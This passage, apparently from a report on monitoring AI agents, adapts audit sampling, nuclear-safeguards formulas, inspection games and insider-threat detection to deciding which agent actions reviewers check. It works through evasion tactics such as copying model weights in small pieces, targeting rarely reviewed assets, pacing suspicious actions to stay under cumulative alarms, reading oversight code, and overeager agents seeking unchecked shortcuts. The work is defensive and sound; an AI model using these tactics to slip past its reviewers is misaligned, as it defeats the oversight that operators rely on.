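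A monitor could use an automatic detector's suspicion score in the same way, to review suspicious actions more often without distorting the estimate for the rest. But the score should not push any action's chance of review close to zero. If a harmful low-signature action had a 1 in 10,000 chance of review, reviewers would almost never find it, and when they did, the estimate of total harm would jump enormously.

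### When reviewers miss what they open

The limit of 270 depends on perfect recall on review, and audit formulas generally make the same assumption. The PCAOB uses the term "nonsampling risk" for errors that do not come from sampling, including an auditor's failure to recognise a misstatement in a document he is examining. Such failures could make an audit ineffective even if he examined everything. The wording in force until 15 December 2026 says that good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible, and the standard's risk formula treats it as negligible. That may be reasonable when an auditor is comparing an invoice with a ledger, but it is harder to justify when a reviewer has to judge whether a one-line change to a log filter was tidying or sabotage.

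Other inspectors explicitly include recall in their plans. NAPPO, North America's plant-protection organisation, describes an international standard for inspecting plant shipments in which the parameters include sample size, confidence level and "efficacy of detection".

In the example, suppose that reviewers recognise half of the harmful actions they open. Each of the 200 sampled reviews is then only half as likely to expose harm, and the limit outside the critical group doubles:

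3 × 18,000 ÷ (200 × 0.5) = 540

The effect on the critical group is more serious. Reviewers still open all 100 critical actions, but on average they mistake half of the harmful ones for legitimate. If four were harmful, reviewers would miss all four with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so a clean day no longer rules out four harmful critical actions at 95% confidence. Their combined weight would be 2,000, nearly four times the limit for the actions that reviewers only sampled.

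The operator could therefore do better by moving 100 reviews from scratch files and shared code to a second review of every critical action. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, recall on critical actions rises to 0.75, and a day on which reviewers find nothing harmful could still include up to two harmful critical actions, instead of four. Their total weight would be 1,000 rather than 2,000, while the limit on the other actions would double again, to 1,080. But two people who read the same short log entry will tend to make the same mistake, in which case the second review adds little. Giving the first reviewer more context, such as the agent's task and the steps before and after the action, may raise recall more than a second review of the same entry.

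### What nuclear inspectors do about small falsifications

Nuclear inspectors have to plan for both selecting a falsified item and recognizing from a measurement that it is false. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries have not diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses. The operator of a plant declares how much material each container holds, and inspectors measure a sample of the containers. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, selection and recognition have separate probabilities, and detection requires both.

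It also distinguishes three sizes of falsification. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing from an item. In a partial defect, some fraction is still there. In a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing. A crude instrument is enough to detect a gross defect. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) describes viewers that form an image of the Cherenkov light from spent fuel in a storage pond. The agency has approved these to confirm that the fuel is present, which is a check for gross defects. Finding a bias defect takes a precise measurement, and inspectors can make fewer of those, so some plans divide the sample among two or three methods and use as few of the most precise measurements as possible.

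The number of items to check follows from the formula:

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*d*))

*N* is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and *d* is the number of altered items (in the earlier formula for the value of a review, *d* was the recall on review). If inspectors check *n* of the *N* items, any one altered item escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, and all *d* of them escape with probability about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to β and solving for *n* gives the formula. The formula is slightly cautious. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that an exact calculation gives the same number of checks, or up to three fewer, in all cases relevant to safeguards.

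With 1,000 items and β = 0.05, inspectors need 950 checks if one item is altered, about 259 if 10 are, and about 30 if 100 are. A thief who spreads a theft over many items makes an inspector much more likely to pick one of them, but he also takes less from each, so each altered item looks more like an unaltered one.

A worked example in the IAEA's technical manual (1982) shows both effects. A fuel plant has 12,000 items containing 20 kg of uranium each, and inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg. A thief who empties items completely has to empty 75, and inspectors need 470 simple checks to have that chance of finding one. A thief who takes only 4 kg from each item has to alter 375, and 96 checks are enough with a finer instrument that detects a 20% shortfall. The simple instrument cannot detect losses this small, however many items inspectors check. Inspectors need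 both samples because they do not know which method the thief will use.

In the manual's model, an instrument always detects a shortage above its threshold and never detects one below it. People who review agent actions have no such sharp threshold, so treating their recall as a probability is more useful. If reviewers recognise each altered item they open with probability *r*, independently of the others, the number of checks needed is the formula's result divided by *r*. The table gives the checks needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one altered item in 1,000.

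| Altered items | Recall of 1 | Recall of 0.5 | Recall of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | Not possible: checking all 1,000 gives 50% | Not possible: checking all 1,000 gives 10% |
| 10 | 259 | 518 | Not possible: checking all 1,000 gives 65% |
| 100 | 30 | 60 | 296 |

Someone who copies model weights in 100 small pieces instead of 10 large ones is less likely to be caught only if the smaller pieces reduce recall to less than about a ninth of what it was. Otherwise, the extra chances of being sampled outweigh the lower chance that a reviewer recognizes a sampled piece. How much small pieces reduce recall depends on the reviewers and what they can see, and can't be calculated from the formula.

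The top row matters most for low-signature actions, such as reading a credential or editing a log filter, which often leave only one altered item to find. A sample much smaller than the whole log is unlikely to include that item, and with a recall of 0.5, even checking the whole log misses it half the time. The operator therefore has to review every such action with high recall, prevent it, or make it reversible. Sampling suits harm that builds up over many actions, such as copying weights in pieces.

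Inspectors can also catch harm that builds up by adding together small differences across many items. According to *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests*, the agency's plans compare the difference between each item's measured and declared amounts with a threshold. The paper studies an additional test that combines these differences across all the sampled items, and describes it as better at detecting bias defects. Suppose that 100 items are each 1% short and that the instrument has a random error of 5%. No single shortage stands out, but together they come to 100% of one item. The random errors largely cancel and typically add up to about 50%, so the total shortage is twice the usual error. A badly calibrated instrument could produce a similar total without any theft, because its errors all point the same way and do not cancel. A monitor can apply the same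 idea by adding up how much of a model's weights an agent has copied over a month, rather than judging each copy alone.

### One rule from two fields

The safeguards formula is also related to monetary-unit sampling. The 1982 manual shows that when many items are altered, the number of checks for a group of items is close to −ln β times the amount of material in the group, divided by the amount whose loss inspectors want to detect. For β = 0.05, −ln β is about 3. Auditors calculate their number of picks with the same expression, using the recorded amount instead of the amount of material and the tolerable error instead of the loss. Both methods assign checks in proportion to what a group contains. For the 12,000 items of uranium, this approximation gives 479 or 480 checks, compared with 470 from the fuller formula.

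The manual also shows that a thief gains nothing by dividing the theft among different groups. In its example, inspectors set the sample for each of seven groups as if the whole 1,500 kg might disappear from that group alone. Across three ways of spreading the loss, a thief might have a 30% or 60% chance of escaping notice in any one group, but the chance of escaping in all of them stays between 4.3% and 4.9%. A monitor that sets its samples this way for each kind of asset would have the same protection against a theft spread across several kinds, as long as the harm adds up as kilograms do.

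The safeguards formula assumes every item in a group holds the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the case where the amounts vary and a thief empties as few items as possible. Agent actions vary far more than fuel containers, by a factor of 500 in the example, so a monitor should apply the formula only within groups of similar weight.

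### Actions with too little weight

Monetary-unit sampling assumes that an entry's true value lies between zero and the recorded amount, which is a well-known weakness. The less an entry records, the less likely the auditor is to check it, so the auditor tends to miss entries that should have been much larger. An entry recorded as zero is never selected. The AICPA guide advises auditors who expect understatements to design the sample differently or run a separate test. How much this matters depends on the account. In the studies that the National Academies' report describes, errors in money owed by customers were mostly overstatements, errors in inventory were overstatements and understatements about equally often, and errors in money owed to suppliers tended to be understatements.

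An asset with too low a weight is the monitoring equivalent of an understatement. Suppose a script in a scratch folder contains a working key to the model weights. Reading or changing the script counts as a scratch action of weight 1, with a 1.1% chance of review, although its true weight may be 500. At that weight, the upper limit of 270 would also be invalid, because this one action exceeds it.

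A random floor is a partial remedy. The monitor reserves some reviews for actions that it picks uniformly at random. The PCAOB requires that every item in a sampled population have some opportunity of selection, though it does not prescribe a floor. In the example, a floor would change little because scratch files are so numerous that they already receive 100 reviews. But if the operator had given scratch actions a weight of 0.01, they would get only about 2 of the 200 reviews outside the critical group. Reserving 50 of those 200 for uniform selection would give scratch files about 45 reviews from the floor alone, and would lower the chance of review for a shared-code action from 22% to about 17%.

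Even with that floor, a single harmful scratch action has only about a 0.5% chance of review. The floor is much more likely to catch a mistake in the weights that affects many actions. If 1% of scratch actions touched a live credential, the 50 uniform reviews would have a 37% chance of including at least one of them in a day and a 96% chance over a week. The operator could then correct the weight for all of them. These figures assume that the reviewer notices the credential and that agents do not choose their actions with the sampling plan in mind.

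Another remedy is to set each action's weight by the most harm it could do. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes a similar method, in which auditors sample batches of ballots in proportion to the largest error each batch could contain. Auditors can calculate that maximum for ballots, but nobody knows the maximum harm for a scratch file, and guessing high loosens the limit. If the operator raised the weight of every scratch action from 1 to 10 to be safe, the total outside the critical group would grow from 18,000 to 99,000, and the limit after 200 clean reviews would rise from 270 to 1,485.

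No choice of sampling weights helps with actions missing from the log. The PCAOB warns that auditors cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, an auditor can start from shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts. A monitor can likewise start from records the agent cannot edit, such as a credential service's own list of logins, and look for the matching entries in the agent's log. If an auditor testing a company's controls cannot examine a selected item, the PCAOB says the auditor should ordinarily count it as a failure of the control. Similarly, if the record of a selected agent action is missing or unreadable, reviewers should count it as a failure of the log rather than replace it with an action that is easier to check.

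## Game theory: allocating checks when they can be anticipated

Audit sampling plans treat the harmful actions as fixed before anyone draws the sample. But an adversary who knows the plan can choose an action that reviewers rarely check. Game theorists study such responses with inspection games, where an inspector with limited resources checks whether others are keeping to agreed rules, and with security games, where a defender has more targets than guards. In a typical security game, the defender commits to a policy of random checks. The adversary knows the probability of each check but not the result of the draw, and chooses the attack with the best expected outcome. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that police at Los Angeles International Airport have used this approach to randomise road checkpoints, and that the US Federal Air Marshal Service has used it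 to schedule marshals on international flights.

### The equalising rule

Suppose that agents take one action a day on each of three assets, whose weights are 100, 50 and 10, and that an adversary will make one of these actions harmful. Reviewers have time to open only one action a day, so their coverage of the three assets adds up to 1. If they recognise every harmful action they open, the expected loss from an attack on an asset is:

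(1 − coverage) × weight

An adversary who wants to do the most harm attacks the asset where this figure is highest. If one asset stands out, the defender can improve the worst case by moving some coverage to it from the others. This stops helping only when every covered asset has the same expected loss, *T*. An asset that weighs less than *T* needs no coverage, because an attack on it costs less than *T* even if nobody checks. Each covered asset therefore gets coverage of 1 − *T* ÷ weight. If *k* assets share *B* units of coverage, adding up these amounts and solving for *T* gives:

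*T* = (*k* − *B*) ÷ (the sum of 1 ÷ weight over the covered assets)

For the assets weighing 100 and 50, *T* is (2 − 1) ÷ (1/100 + 1/50), or about 33. Their coverage is 2/3 and 1/3 respectively, and the third asset gets none because its weight is below 33. If reviewers always opened the action on the top asset, the adversary would attack the second one and cause a loss of 50. If they spread their coverage evenly, an attack on the top asset would cause an average loss of 67. Sampling in proportion to weight, as auditors do, gives coverage of about 63%, 31% and 6%. Its worst expected loss is 37.5, close to the best plan's 33, even though auditors did not design it with an adversary in mind.

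Deutsch, Golany and colleagues worked out every equilibrium of a more general game in *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (2013), meaning every pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Their formulas give the same coverage for these three assets. In equilibrium, the adversary attacks the top asset a third of the time and the second asset two thirds of the time. Attack probability times asset weight is then 33 for both, so reviewing either one prevents the same expected loss.

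Against an adversary, the probability of harm depends on the coverage, so it is no longer a given number as it was in the earlier formula for the value of a review. If a defender moved all the coverage to the second asset because most past attacks had hit it, the top asset would be open to a loss of 100.

The best plan also depends on how much review coverage is available. With less than half a unit, such as one review every three days, the defender should put all of it on the top asset, which remains the most attractive target even then. The second asset should get coverage only when the total exceeds half a unit, and the third only when it exceeds 1.7 units.

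When some assets attract more actions than others, the rule is the same, but covering a busy asset takes more reviews. In the earlier log of 10,000 actions, the 300 reviews would go to about 98 of the 100 critical actions, 202 of the 900 shared-code actions and none of the scratch actions. The worst expected loss from a single harmful action would be 7.8, compared with 8.9 under sampling by weight. The improvement comes from dropping the 100 scratch reviews, which are of little use against an adversary who needs only one action but help limit the total harm from many small ones.

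### Recall, penalties and what the adversary wants

If reviewers recognise only some of the harmful actions they open, the expected loss from an attack becomes:

(1 − recall × coverage) × weight

If recall falls to 0.8 on every asset, the worst expected loss rises from 33 to 40, and the best coverage of the top asset rises from 67% to 75%. If recall is 0.8 on the top asset and perfect on the second, the best coverage of the top asset is 77%. Lower recall therefore increases the top asset's coverage here, although it makes a review less worthwhile in the formula for the value of a review. An adversary is drawn to actions that reviewers find hard to judge, so those actions may need more reviews.

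At a recall of 0.5, the whole unit of coverage goes to the top asset, and an attack there still causes an average loss of 50. Further units would not reduce that loss, because the top asset already has full coverage. Deutsch and colleagues found the same kind of ceiling in games that limit the resources an inspector can use at any one site. In the log of 10,000 actions, a recall of 0.5 leaves an expected loss of 250 from a harmful critical action unless reviewers use their other 200 reviews to judge the critical actions better.

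So far, the adversary has lost nothing by being caught. Suppose instead that it gains 100, 50 or 10 from an undetected attack on the three assets and loses 50 if reviewers catch it. The defender now equalises the adversary's expected gain across the assets. With one unit of coverage, split 60–40 between the top two assets, that gain is 10, compared with 33 without the penalty. Reducing it to zero takes 1.33 units, whereas without the penalty it would take three, which means reviewing everything. Deutsch and colleagues describe an earlier model with a similar result: inspectors would probably have to check everything unless they could impose a heavy penalty in retaliation.

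An employee may fear dismissal or prosecution, but it is unclear what could serve as a penalty for an AI agent. An operator can shut an agent down, retrain it or take away its permissions, but these measures deter it only if they interfere with something it is trying to achieve. An outsider who has taken over an agent may lose only one way into the system.

The adversary's gains may also differ from the owner's losses. Suppose the adversary gains 100 from attacking asset A and 50 from attacking asset B, while the owner would lose 10 on A and 200 on B. With just under half a unit of coverage, all on A, the adversary attacks A and the owner's expected loss is about 5. With slightly more than half a unit, the adversary attacks B about 5% of the time in equilibrium, and the owner's expected loss jumps to about 14. Deutsch and colleagues showed that extra inspection resources can leave an owner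 worse off in this way. This happens when neither side commits first, and an owner who can commit to a policy in advance can avoid it by keeping A the more attractive target.

### Fixed and random orders for reviewing alerts

Reviewers often work through alerts by type, in order of priority, until their time runs out. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017) models an adversary who can infer this order and choose an attack whose alerts reviewers are unlikely to reach. The defender responds by choosing the order at random, with some orders more likely than others. The best probabilities are hard to compute because the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of alert types.

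Laszka and colleagues developed a faster approximate method and tested it with five weekdays of records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Staff had opened patient files 8,481,767 times and set off 863,989 alerts, for example by viewing a colleague's file or that of someone with the same surname. The test used only three departments and 12 patients so that the researchers could also calculate the exact answer, and the approximate method came very close to it. They did not measure how much a random order gains over a fixed one, so their result mainly shows that a defender can calculate a good policy.

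Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, in *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*, object to the obvious policy of checking only alerts from high-value assets, because an attacker who learns of it can avoid detection indefinitely by working on less valuable ones. They developed their model with experts from the US Air Force, whose systems produce millions of alerts a day, of which thousands remain for analysts after automatic screening. The model accounts for how long each analyst needs to check an alert and how effective the analyst is against each kind of attack. This effectiveness corresponds to recall on review.

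Schlenker and colleagues then compared three policies in 30 randomly generated games, where the defender lost between 1 and 10 for each missed attack. With 20 systems, 10 analysts and four types of alert, the average expected loss was 7.52 under the calculated random policy, 9.09 when analysts started with the highest-priority alerts from the most critical systems, and 9.65 when they allocated their time at random without regard to priority. Following strict priority was only slightly better than ignoring it, because it overprotected some systems and left others exposed.

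The objection is right about detection, but the harm can be smaller than it implies. In the three-asset example, checking only the top asset pushes the adversary to one that weighs half as much, which is still a better result than spreading coverage evenly would give. The policy does worst when the adversary can repeat the smaller attack day after day, since reviewers will never see it. The equalising plan prevents this while still covering the top asset twice as often as the second, and it cuts the worst expected loss from 50 to 33. When coverage is below half a unit, the objection doesn't apply, and checking only the top asset is the best plan.

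Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, extended the model of Laszka and colleagues. They limited the time reviewers could spend on each type of alert, so that one busy type could not use up the whole budget, and they included many potential attackers, who may decide not to attack. Their hospital data covered 28 workdays and 48.6 million accesses, about 80% of which were repeat views of a patient's file by the same employee on the same day. They randomly sampled employees and patients involved in alerts, which gave 2,500 possible accesses.

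Their policy did better than all three alternatives they tested. Auditing alert types in a fixed order, starting with the most harmful violations, did very poorly because attackers could predict it. When the auditor had time for 90 audits a day, less than a quarter of the average number of alerts, its loss under the new policy fell to zero because no attacker found an attack worthwhile. The method gave similar results on a set of 1,000 credit applications, where the alerts marked possible fraud.

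The fall to zero depends on the penalty. The attackers in the hospital test gained between 10 and 27 from a violation and lost 15 if caught. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these values ad hoc and had not established how sensitive the advantage is to such choices. The alerts in both tests came from real records, but the attackers were simulated and chose perfectly. The results therefore show how much a defender loses by using a predictable order if attackers exploit it, but not how often real attackers do.

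### Warnings and preliminary checks

A defender can also influence an adversary between the request and the review. Yan and colleagues (2019) modelled a system that sometimes warns a user who makes a suspicious request that the access may be investigated. The user can then go ahead or give up, and auditors choose which accesses to check at the end of each day.

For example, one type of alert flags access by an employee with the same surname as the patient. In the paper's model, the attacker gains 400 from an unaudited violation and loses 2,000 if caught, while the auditor loses 400 from a missed violation and gains 100 from catching one. If auditors can check 10% of these alerts, then without warnings the attacker expects to gain 0.9 × 400 − 0.1 × 2,000 = 160 and goes ahead, and the auditor loses 350 on average.

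Now suppose the system warns a random 60% of users and auditors check only that group. A warned user has a 1 in 6 chance of an audit, which reduces an attacker's expected gain to zero, and in the model the attacker then gives up. The other 40% of attacks succeed, so the auditor's expected loss falls from 350 to 0.4 × 400 = 160 without any extra audits.

Yan and colleagues proved that the best use of warnings never leaves the auditor worse off, since the auditor can always choose not to warn. The benefit disappears if warnings deter too much legitimate work. They tested the method using about 10.75 million hospital accesses over 56 working days, which produced more than 26,000 alerts. It consistently gave the auditor a better expected result than games without warnings.

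This is harder to apply to AI agents for two reasons. The penalty in the example is five times the gain, and an agent may face no comparable penalty. The method also works only if the attacker cannot keep trying until no warning appears. Yan and colleagues argue that an employee who gives up after a warning has drawn attention to himself, so auditors can watch for another attempt. An operator could do the same only if its monitor linked similar requests made by an agent, or by several copies of it, in separate sessions.

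Liu and Shen's *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games* models a defender who starts with a check that takes few resources and may turn up a clue, and then decides which targets to audit fully. The first check can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm. Liu and Shen proved that, when the decision to audit each target depends only on its own clue, the defender can always do as well as possible by auditing every target where a clue appears. The defender also chooses how many first checks to make, and must make few enough to be able to audit every target where a clue appears, so the result doesn't imply that an operator should run a noisy detector on everything and follow up every alert.

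Liu and Shen tested the idea in randomly generated games. In one set, with 50 targets and an audit budget of 5, they added an investigation budget of 0.1 and found large gains when first checks were reliable and required few resources. In another, the first checks saved more audit resources than they used at every level of accuracy tested.

These games have one attack among 50 or fewer targets, a far higher base rate than in an agent log. First checks have the same false-alarm problem as any other detector, so they too are more useful on critical assets than across the whole log.

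### Adapting to what is in the queue

The best order of review can change during the day as alerts build up. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2020) modelled a contest over many rounds. In each round, the defender sees how many alerts of each type are waiting and chooses some to investigate. The adversary sees these numbers and the defender's policy, but must choose its attacks before knowing which alerts the defender will investigate.

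There are too many possible policies to list, so Tong and colleagues trained neural networks to find good ones. They started with a few policies for each side and calculated each side's best random mixture of them. They then trained a new policy for each side to do as well as possible against the other side's mixture, added it to the collection and recalculated the mixtures. They repeated these steps until neither side could improve noticeably, which took fewer than 15 repetitions.

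In a test with Suricata, a widely available intrusion detector, the learned policy did 50% better than spreading the budget evenly over alert types. Spreading it evenly did much better than following Suricata's built-in priorities. Those priorities rank alerts rather than assets, so this is evidence against checking in a predictable order, but not against weighting checks by asset value. In a fraud-detection test, the learned policy typically did at least 25% better than the alternatives, which included the earlier methods of Laszka and colleagues and Yan and colleagues. Although those methods choose at random, in some cases they did worse than spreading the budget evenly because they ignored the current queue.

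Tong and colleagues also tested their learned policy when the defender was wrong about the adversary. It still had the lowest loss when the defender overestimated or underestimated how many attacks the adversary could carry out. In the intrusion test, it also did best against adversaries who followed simpler rules instead of choosing the best response. In the fraud test, however, the 2018 method of Yan and colleagues did 7% better against an adversary who took the most rewarding attacks first. A policy designed for the most capable adversary can thus be slightly too cautious against a less capable one.

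### When the agent is careless or overeager

A careless agent makes mistakes without considering where reviewers look, so the probability of harm on each asset does not depend on how reviews are allocated. The defender should rank reviews by probability, weight and recall, as in the earlier formula. Random coverage has no special advantage, because the agent is not trying to predict reviews. Penalties do not deter the agent, since it does not know it is doing harm.

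The table compares four plans for the three assets, assuming perfect recall. For each plan, it gives the expected loss from one harmful action by an adversary who knows the plan, and from one by each of two kinds of careless agent. The first kind is equally likely to harm each asset. The second kind's harmful actions affect the top asset 10% of the time, the second 20% and the third 70%.

| Plan | Coverage of the three assets | Adversary who knows the plan | Careless, equally likely on each | Careless, mostly on the third |
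|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top asset only | 100%, 0%, 0% | 50 | 20 | 17 |
| Equalising | 67%, 33%, 0% | 33 | 26 | 17 |
| In proportion to weight | 63%, 31%, 6% | 37.5 | 27 | 17 |
| Even | 33%, 33%, 33% | 67 | 36 | 18 |

The equalising plan is no longer the best against the first careless agent, but its limit of 33 still holds, because no pattern of mistakes can do more harm on average than the worst attack. Every weighted plan still beats even coverage in all three columns, although the difference is small when most mistakes fall on the least valuable asset.

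The choice between the first two plans depends on how often the harm is deliberate. If the careless agent is equally likely to harm each asset, the equalising plan is better once more than a quarter of harmful actions come from an adversary who knows the plan. Below that, checking only the top asset is better. The exact threshold depends on these numbers, but an operator who expects nearly all harm to be accidental has less reason to randomise than the security games imply.

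An overeager agent falls between these cases. It may exceed its permissions to finish its task, but it doesn't aim to harm anyone or hide. If a reviewer blocks one route, it may try another that reviewers check less often. Training could have a similar effect. If developers penalise only the shortcuts they catch, the agent may learn to take the ones they rarely check for, without ever planning to avoid review. Random checks offer some protection against this because they cover every route worth taking at least some of the time.

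The protection works even if the operator does not keep the policy secret. Laszka and colleagues assumed that an adversary could obtain the same software as the defender and work out the probabilities. But the operator must keep the result of the draw hidden until the agent has acted. Agents that maintain oversight code may be able to read the sampling rule. The operator can allow this, but should make the draw after they act, on a system that they can neither read nor change.

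### When the weights are uncertain

The equalising rule depends only on the ratios between weights. If an operator underestimates every weight by a factor of ten, the coverage stays the same and only the expected loss changes. An organisation can therefore use the rule without knowing the monetary cost of any loss, as long as it can judge how many times worse one loss would be than another.

Errors in the ratios do matter. If the second asset really weighs 100 instead of 50, the plan with coverage of 2/3 and 1/3 has a worst expected loss of 67, while an equal split between the top two would have kept it to 50. The largest errors involve assets that get no coverage. If the third asset contains a forgotten key and really weighs 500, an adversary who finds it can cause the full loss every time. Sampling by weight would still give this asset a 6% chance of review. A random floor is therefore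 more important under the equalising rule than under sampling by weight.

A more cautious method is to apply the rule to the highest plausible weight for each asset. Suppose the third asset might weigh anything from 10 to 60. Using 60 gives the three assets coverage of about 57%, 14% and 29%, and a worst expected loss of 43. If the third asset does weigh 60, the original plan would have allowed a loss of 60. If it weighs only 10, the worst expected loss is 43 instead of 33. Before choosing the more cautious plan, the operator could spend some of the review time finding out what the third asset gives access to.

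## Experiments in detecting insiders from weak signals

Nuclear inspectors can detect a theft by adding up shortages that are each too small to stand out. Insider-detection systems do something similar with people's behaviour. They estimate what is normal for each person or role, score how far new behaviour departs from it, and combine the scores over days or weeks.

### Baselines for people and roles

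The simplest baseline is a person's own average. Suppose an employee averages 20 opened files a day, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the day-to-day variation) of 5. A day with 35 files is three standard deviations above that average, so it scores 3. A system can compute similar scores for night logins, emails to outside addresses or removable drive use.

Harrell, Master and Dietz (2023), in *Adaptive Detection and Policy Transformation for Insider Threats*, turned company policies into events that a program can count, such as opening files unrelated to one's projects or copying files to a personal drive. They weighted each kind of event and averaged each user's scores over 15 days and over a longer period. They then ranked users by how far each had departed from their own norm, and tested whether the 40 insiders, in a population of about 2,000, appeared in the top 40 places.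 This measure suits a monitor with a review budget because it fixes how many people reviewers examine.

A personal baseline doesn't work for new staff, who have no history, and can miss someone whose behaviour changes slowly enough to shift the baseline with it. Some systems therefore also compare people with colleagues who do the same job. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) includes such a comparison among its scores. This comparison works less well for an administrator whose duties are unlike anyone else's.

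Language models can make looser comparisons. Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, split each user's log into overlapping windows of ten events. For each new window, a program finds the three most similar among the user's previous 500. A language model then compares the new window with those three, looking for new destinations, unusual timing and other changes.

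### Adding scores over time

A score of 1.5 is too common to justify an alarm, but eight in a row are not. The cumulative-sum rule, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, is a standard way to detect such a run:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *x* − *k*)

Here *x* is the score of the latest action and *k* is an allowance the rule subtracts each time. The sum *S* starts at zero and never falls below it, so a long quiet period can't offset an insider's later high scores. The system raises an alarm when *S* reaches a limit, *h*.

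Suppose an insider repeats an action that scores 1.5. A system that judges each action separately, with a threshold of 3, never raises an alarm. With *k* = 1 and *h* = 4, each action adds 0.5 to the sum, which reaches 4 at the eighth action. (In the version that the software company JMP documents, *S* has to exceed *h*, which would delay the alarm to the ninth.)

The cumulative rule can also produce fewer false alarms than a single-action threshold. If harmless scores are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a single-action threshold of 3 gives a false alarm about once in 740 harmless actions. The cumulative rule with *k* = 1 and *h* = 4 gives a false alarm less than once in 10,000 harmless actions. Real logs fit these assumptions less well. For example, an administrator who spends an afternoon moving a database will produce a long run of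 high scores for a legitimate reason, so the actual false alarm rate will usually be higher.

*k* determines how patient an insider has to be to avoid an alarm. With *k* = 1, someone who follows each suspicious action with an ordinary one scoring 0 never gets the sum above 0.5. Lowering *k* to 0.5 catches this pattern at the seventh suspicious action, but also causes a false alarm about once in 340 harmless actions. A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives the usual compromise of setting *k* at half the shift that the monitor is meant to detect. For a shift of 1.5, *k* is 0.75, which triggers the alarm at the sixth repeated action and causes a false alarm about once in 2,000 harmless actions.

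None of these settings helps if harmful actions score no higher than harmless ones. Alghamdi and colleagues also tested their system on simulated network traffic in which infected machines quietly contacted an attacker's server. Detection was no better than chance. Harmful windows of traffic scored slightly lower than harmless ones on several indicators, including unusually large transfers, so adding up those scores would make the attacker look more normal.

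### What asset weight does to the sum

One way to include an asset's value is to multiply *x* by an asset weight. If the repeated action touches credentials with a weight of 2, its score rises from 1.5 to 3. Each action then adds 2 to the sum, and the alarm comes at the second action instead of the eighth. If the action touches a scratch folder with a weight of 0.5, its score is 0.75. That is less than *k*, so the sum stays at zero however often the insider repeats the action.

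The weights in this calculation must differ much less than the losses they represent. With a weight of 500, any action on a critical asset that scored 0.01 above average would immediately raise an alarm, and so would nearly half of all harmless actions on those assets.

Even a weight of 2 burdens people who handle critical assets every day. Suppose an administrator legitimately reads credentials 200 times a day, and the system has learned their habits well enough that their scores average 0. The weight still doubles the random variation in those scores, which raises the false alarm rate from less than one in 10,000 actions to about one in 39. The administrator would then trigger about five false alarms a day instead of less than one every 50 days. Twenty such administrators would trigger about 100 a day.

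The operator could remove the extra alarms by doubling *k* and *h* for these administrators, but that would exactly cancel the weight. Multiplying scores by asset weight lowers the evidence required to raise an alarm, without adding any evidence about whether someone is harmful. That may be worthwhile where the possible loss is very large, but the operator should choose the number of false alarms deliberately. A cleaner method is to estimate the probability of harm from the unweighted sum, then consider the possible loss and the recall on review when deciding which cases to open first.

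### The CERT datasets

Researchers need labelled logs to test such systems, but few organisations will publish records of their employees' behaviour. Most tests therefore use artificial data. The best-known sets come from Carnegie Mellon's CERT programme and the company ExactData, which made them for a US military research programme. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes the method.

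Their program simulates the computer logs of a large organisation over 500 days. It creates employees with friends, managers, interests, personalities and a level of job satisfaction, and gives them computers, files and printers. These traits affect one another. If colleagues lose their jobs, for example, an employee may become less satisfied and start arriving late. The program then adds a few insiders who follow stories written with the help of counter-intelligence experts.

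The versions differ greatly in how rare insiders are:

| Version | Users | Insiders | Users per insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1,000 | 70 | 14 |
| 5.2 | 2,000 | 99 | 20 |
| 6.2 | 4,000 | 5 | 800 |

Harmful actions are much rarer than insiders. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), version 4.2 has 7,316 harmful actions among 32.8 million recorded activities, or about one in 4,500. Version 5.2 has 10,306 among 79.9 million, or about one in 7,700.

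*The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) lists five insider scenarios in version 6.2 of the CERT dataset. In the first, a user starts logging in after hours, uses removable drives and uploads data to Wikileaks before leaving. In the second, a user looks for work with competitors and takes data on a thumb drive. In the third, a system administrator steals a supervisor's credentials with a keylogger, then sends an alarming mass email. In the fourth, a user logs into another person's machine, searches it for files and emails them home over three months. In the fifth, a user angry about layoffs uploads documents to Dropbox.

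Four of the five scenarios involve taking data out of the organisation, and most include something conspicuous. The three-month theft is the closest to a series of low-signature actions. The keystroke recorder involves credentials, but it is much more obvious than reading a password file one already has permission to open. None of the insiders changes oversight code.

Jurišić and Tomičić reviewed 131 studies that used these datasets. Nearly half relied on version 4.2, where one user in 14 is an insider, and less than a quarter used version 6.2. They conclude that published scores overstate how well the methods would work in practice, which they call a "performance bubble". They also found that researchers have no consistent way of dividing data between training and testing. Few studies report how many alerts an analyst has to review to find an insider, which is the figure a monitor with a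 limited budget needs most.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have given the logs to language models, often without training them on labelled insider cases. The table summarises four studies. Some figures, including the false-positive rates for the first two, were calculated from the published counts and scores.

| Study | Data and split | Recall | False-positive rate | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
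| Alghamdi and colleagues, best version | 9,571 windows from 99 insiders' logs; no training | 94% of harmful windows | About 86% of harmless windows | No daily figure, because the windows come from around attacks |
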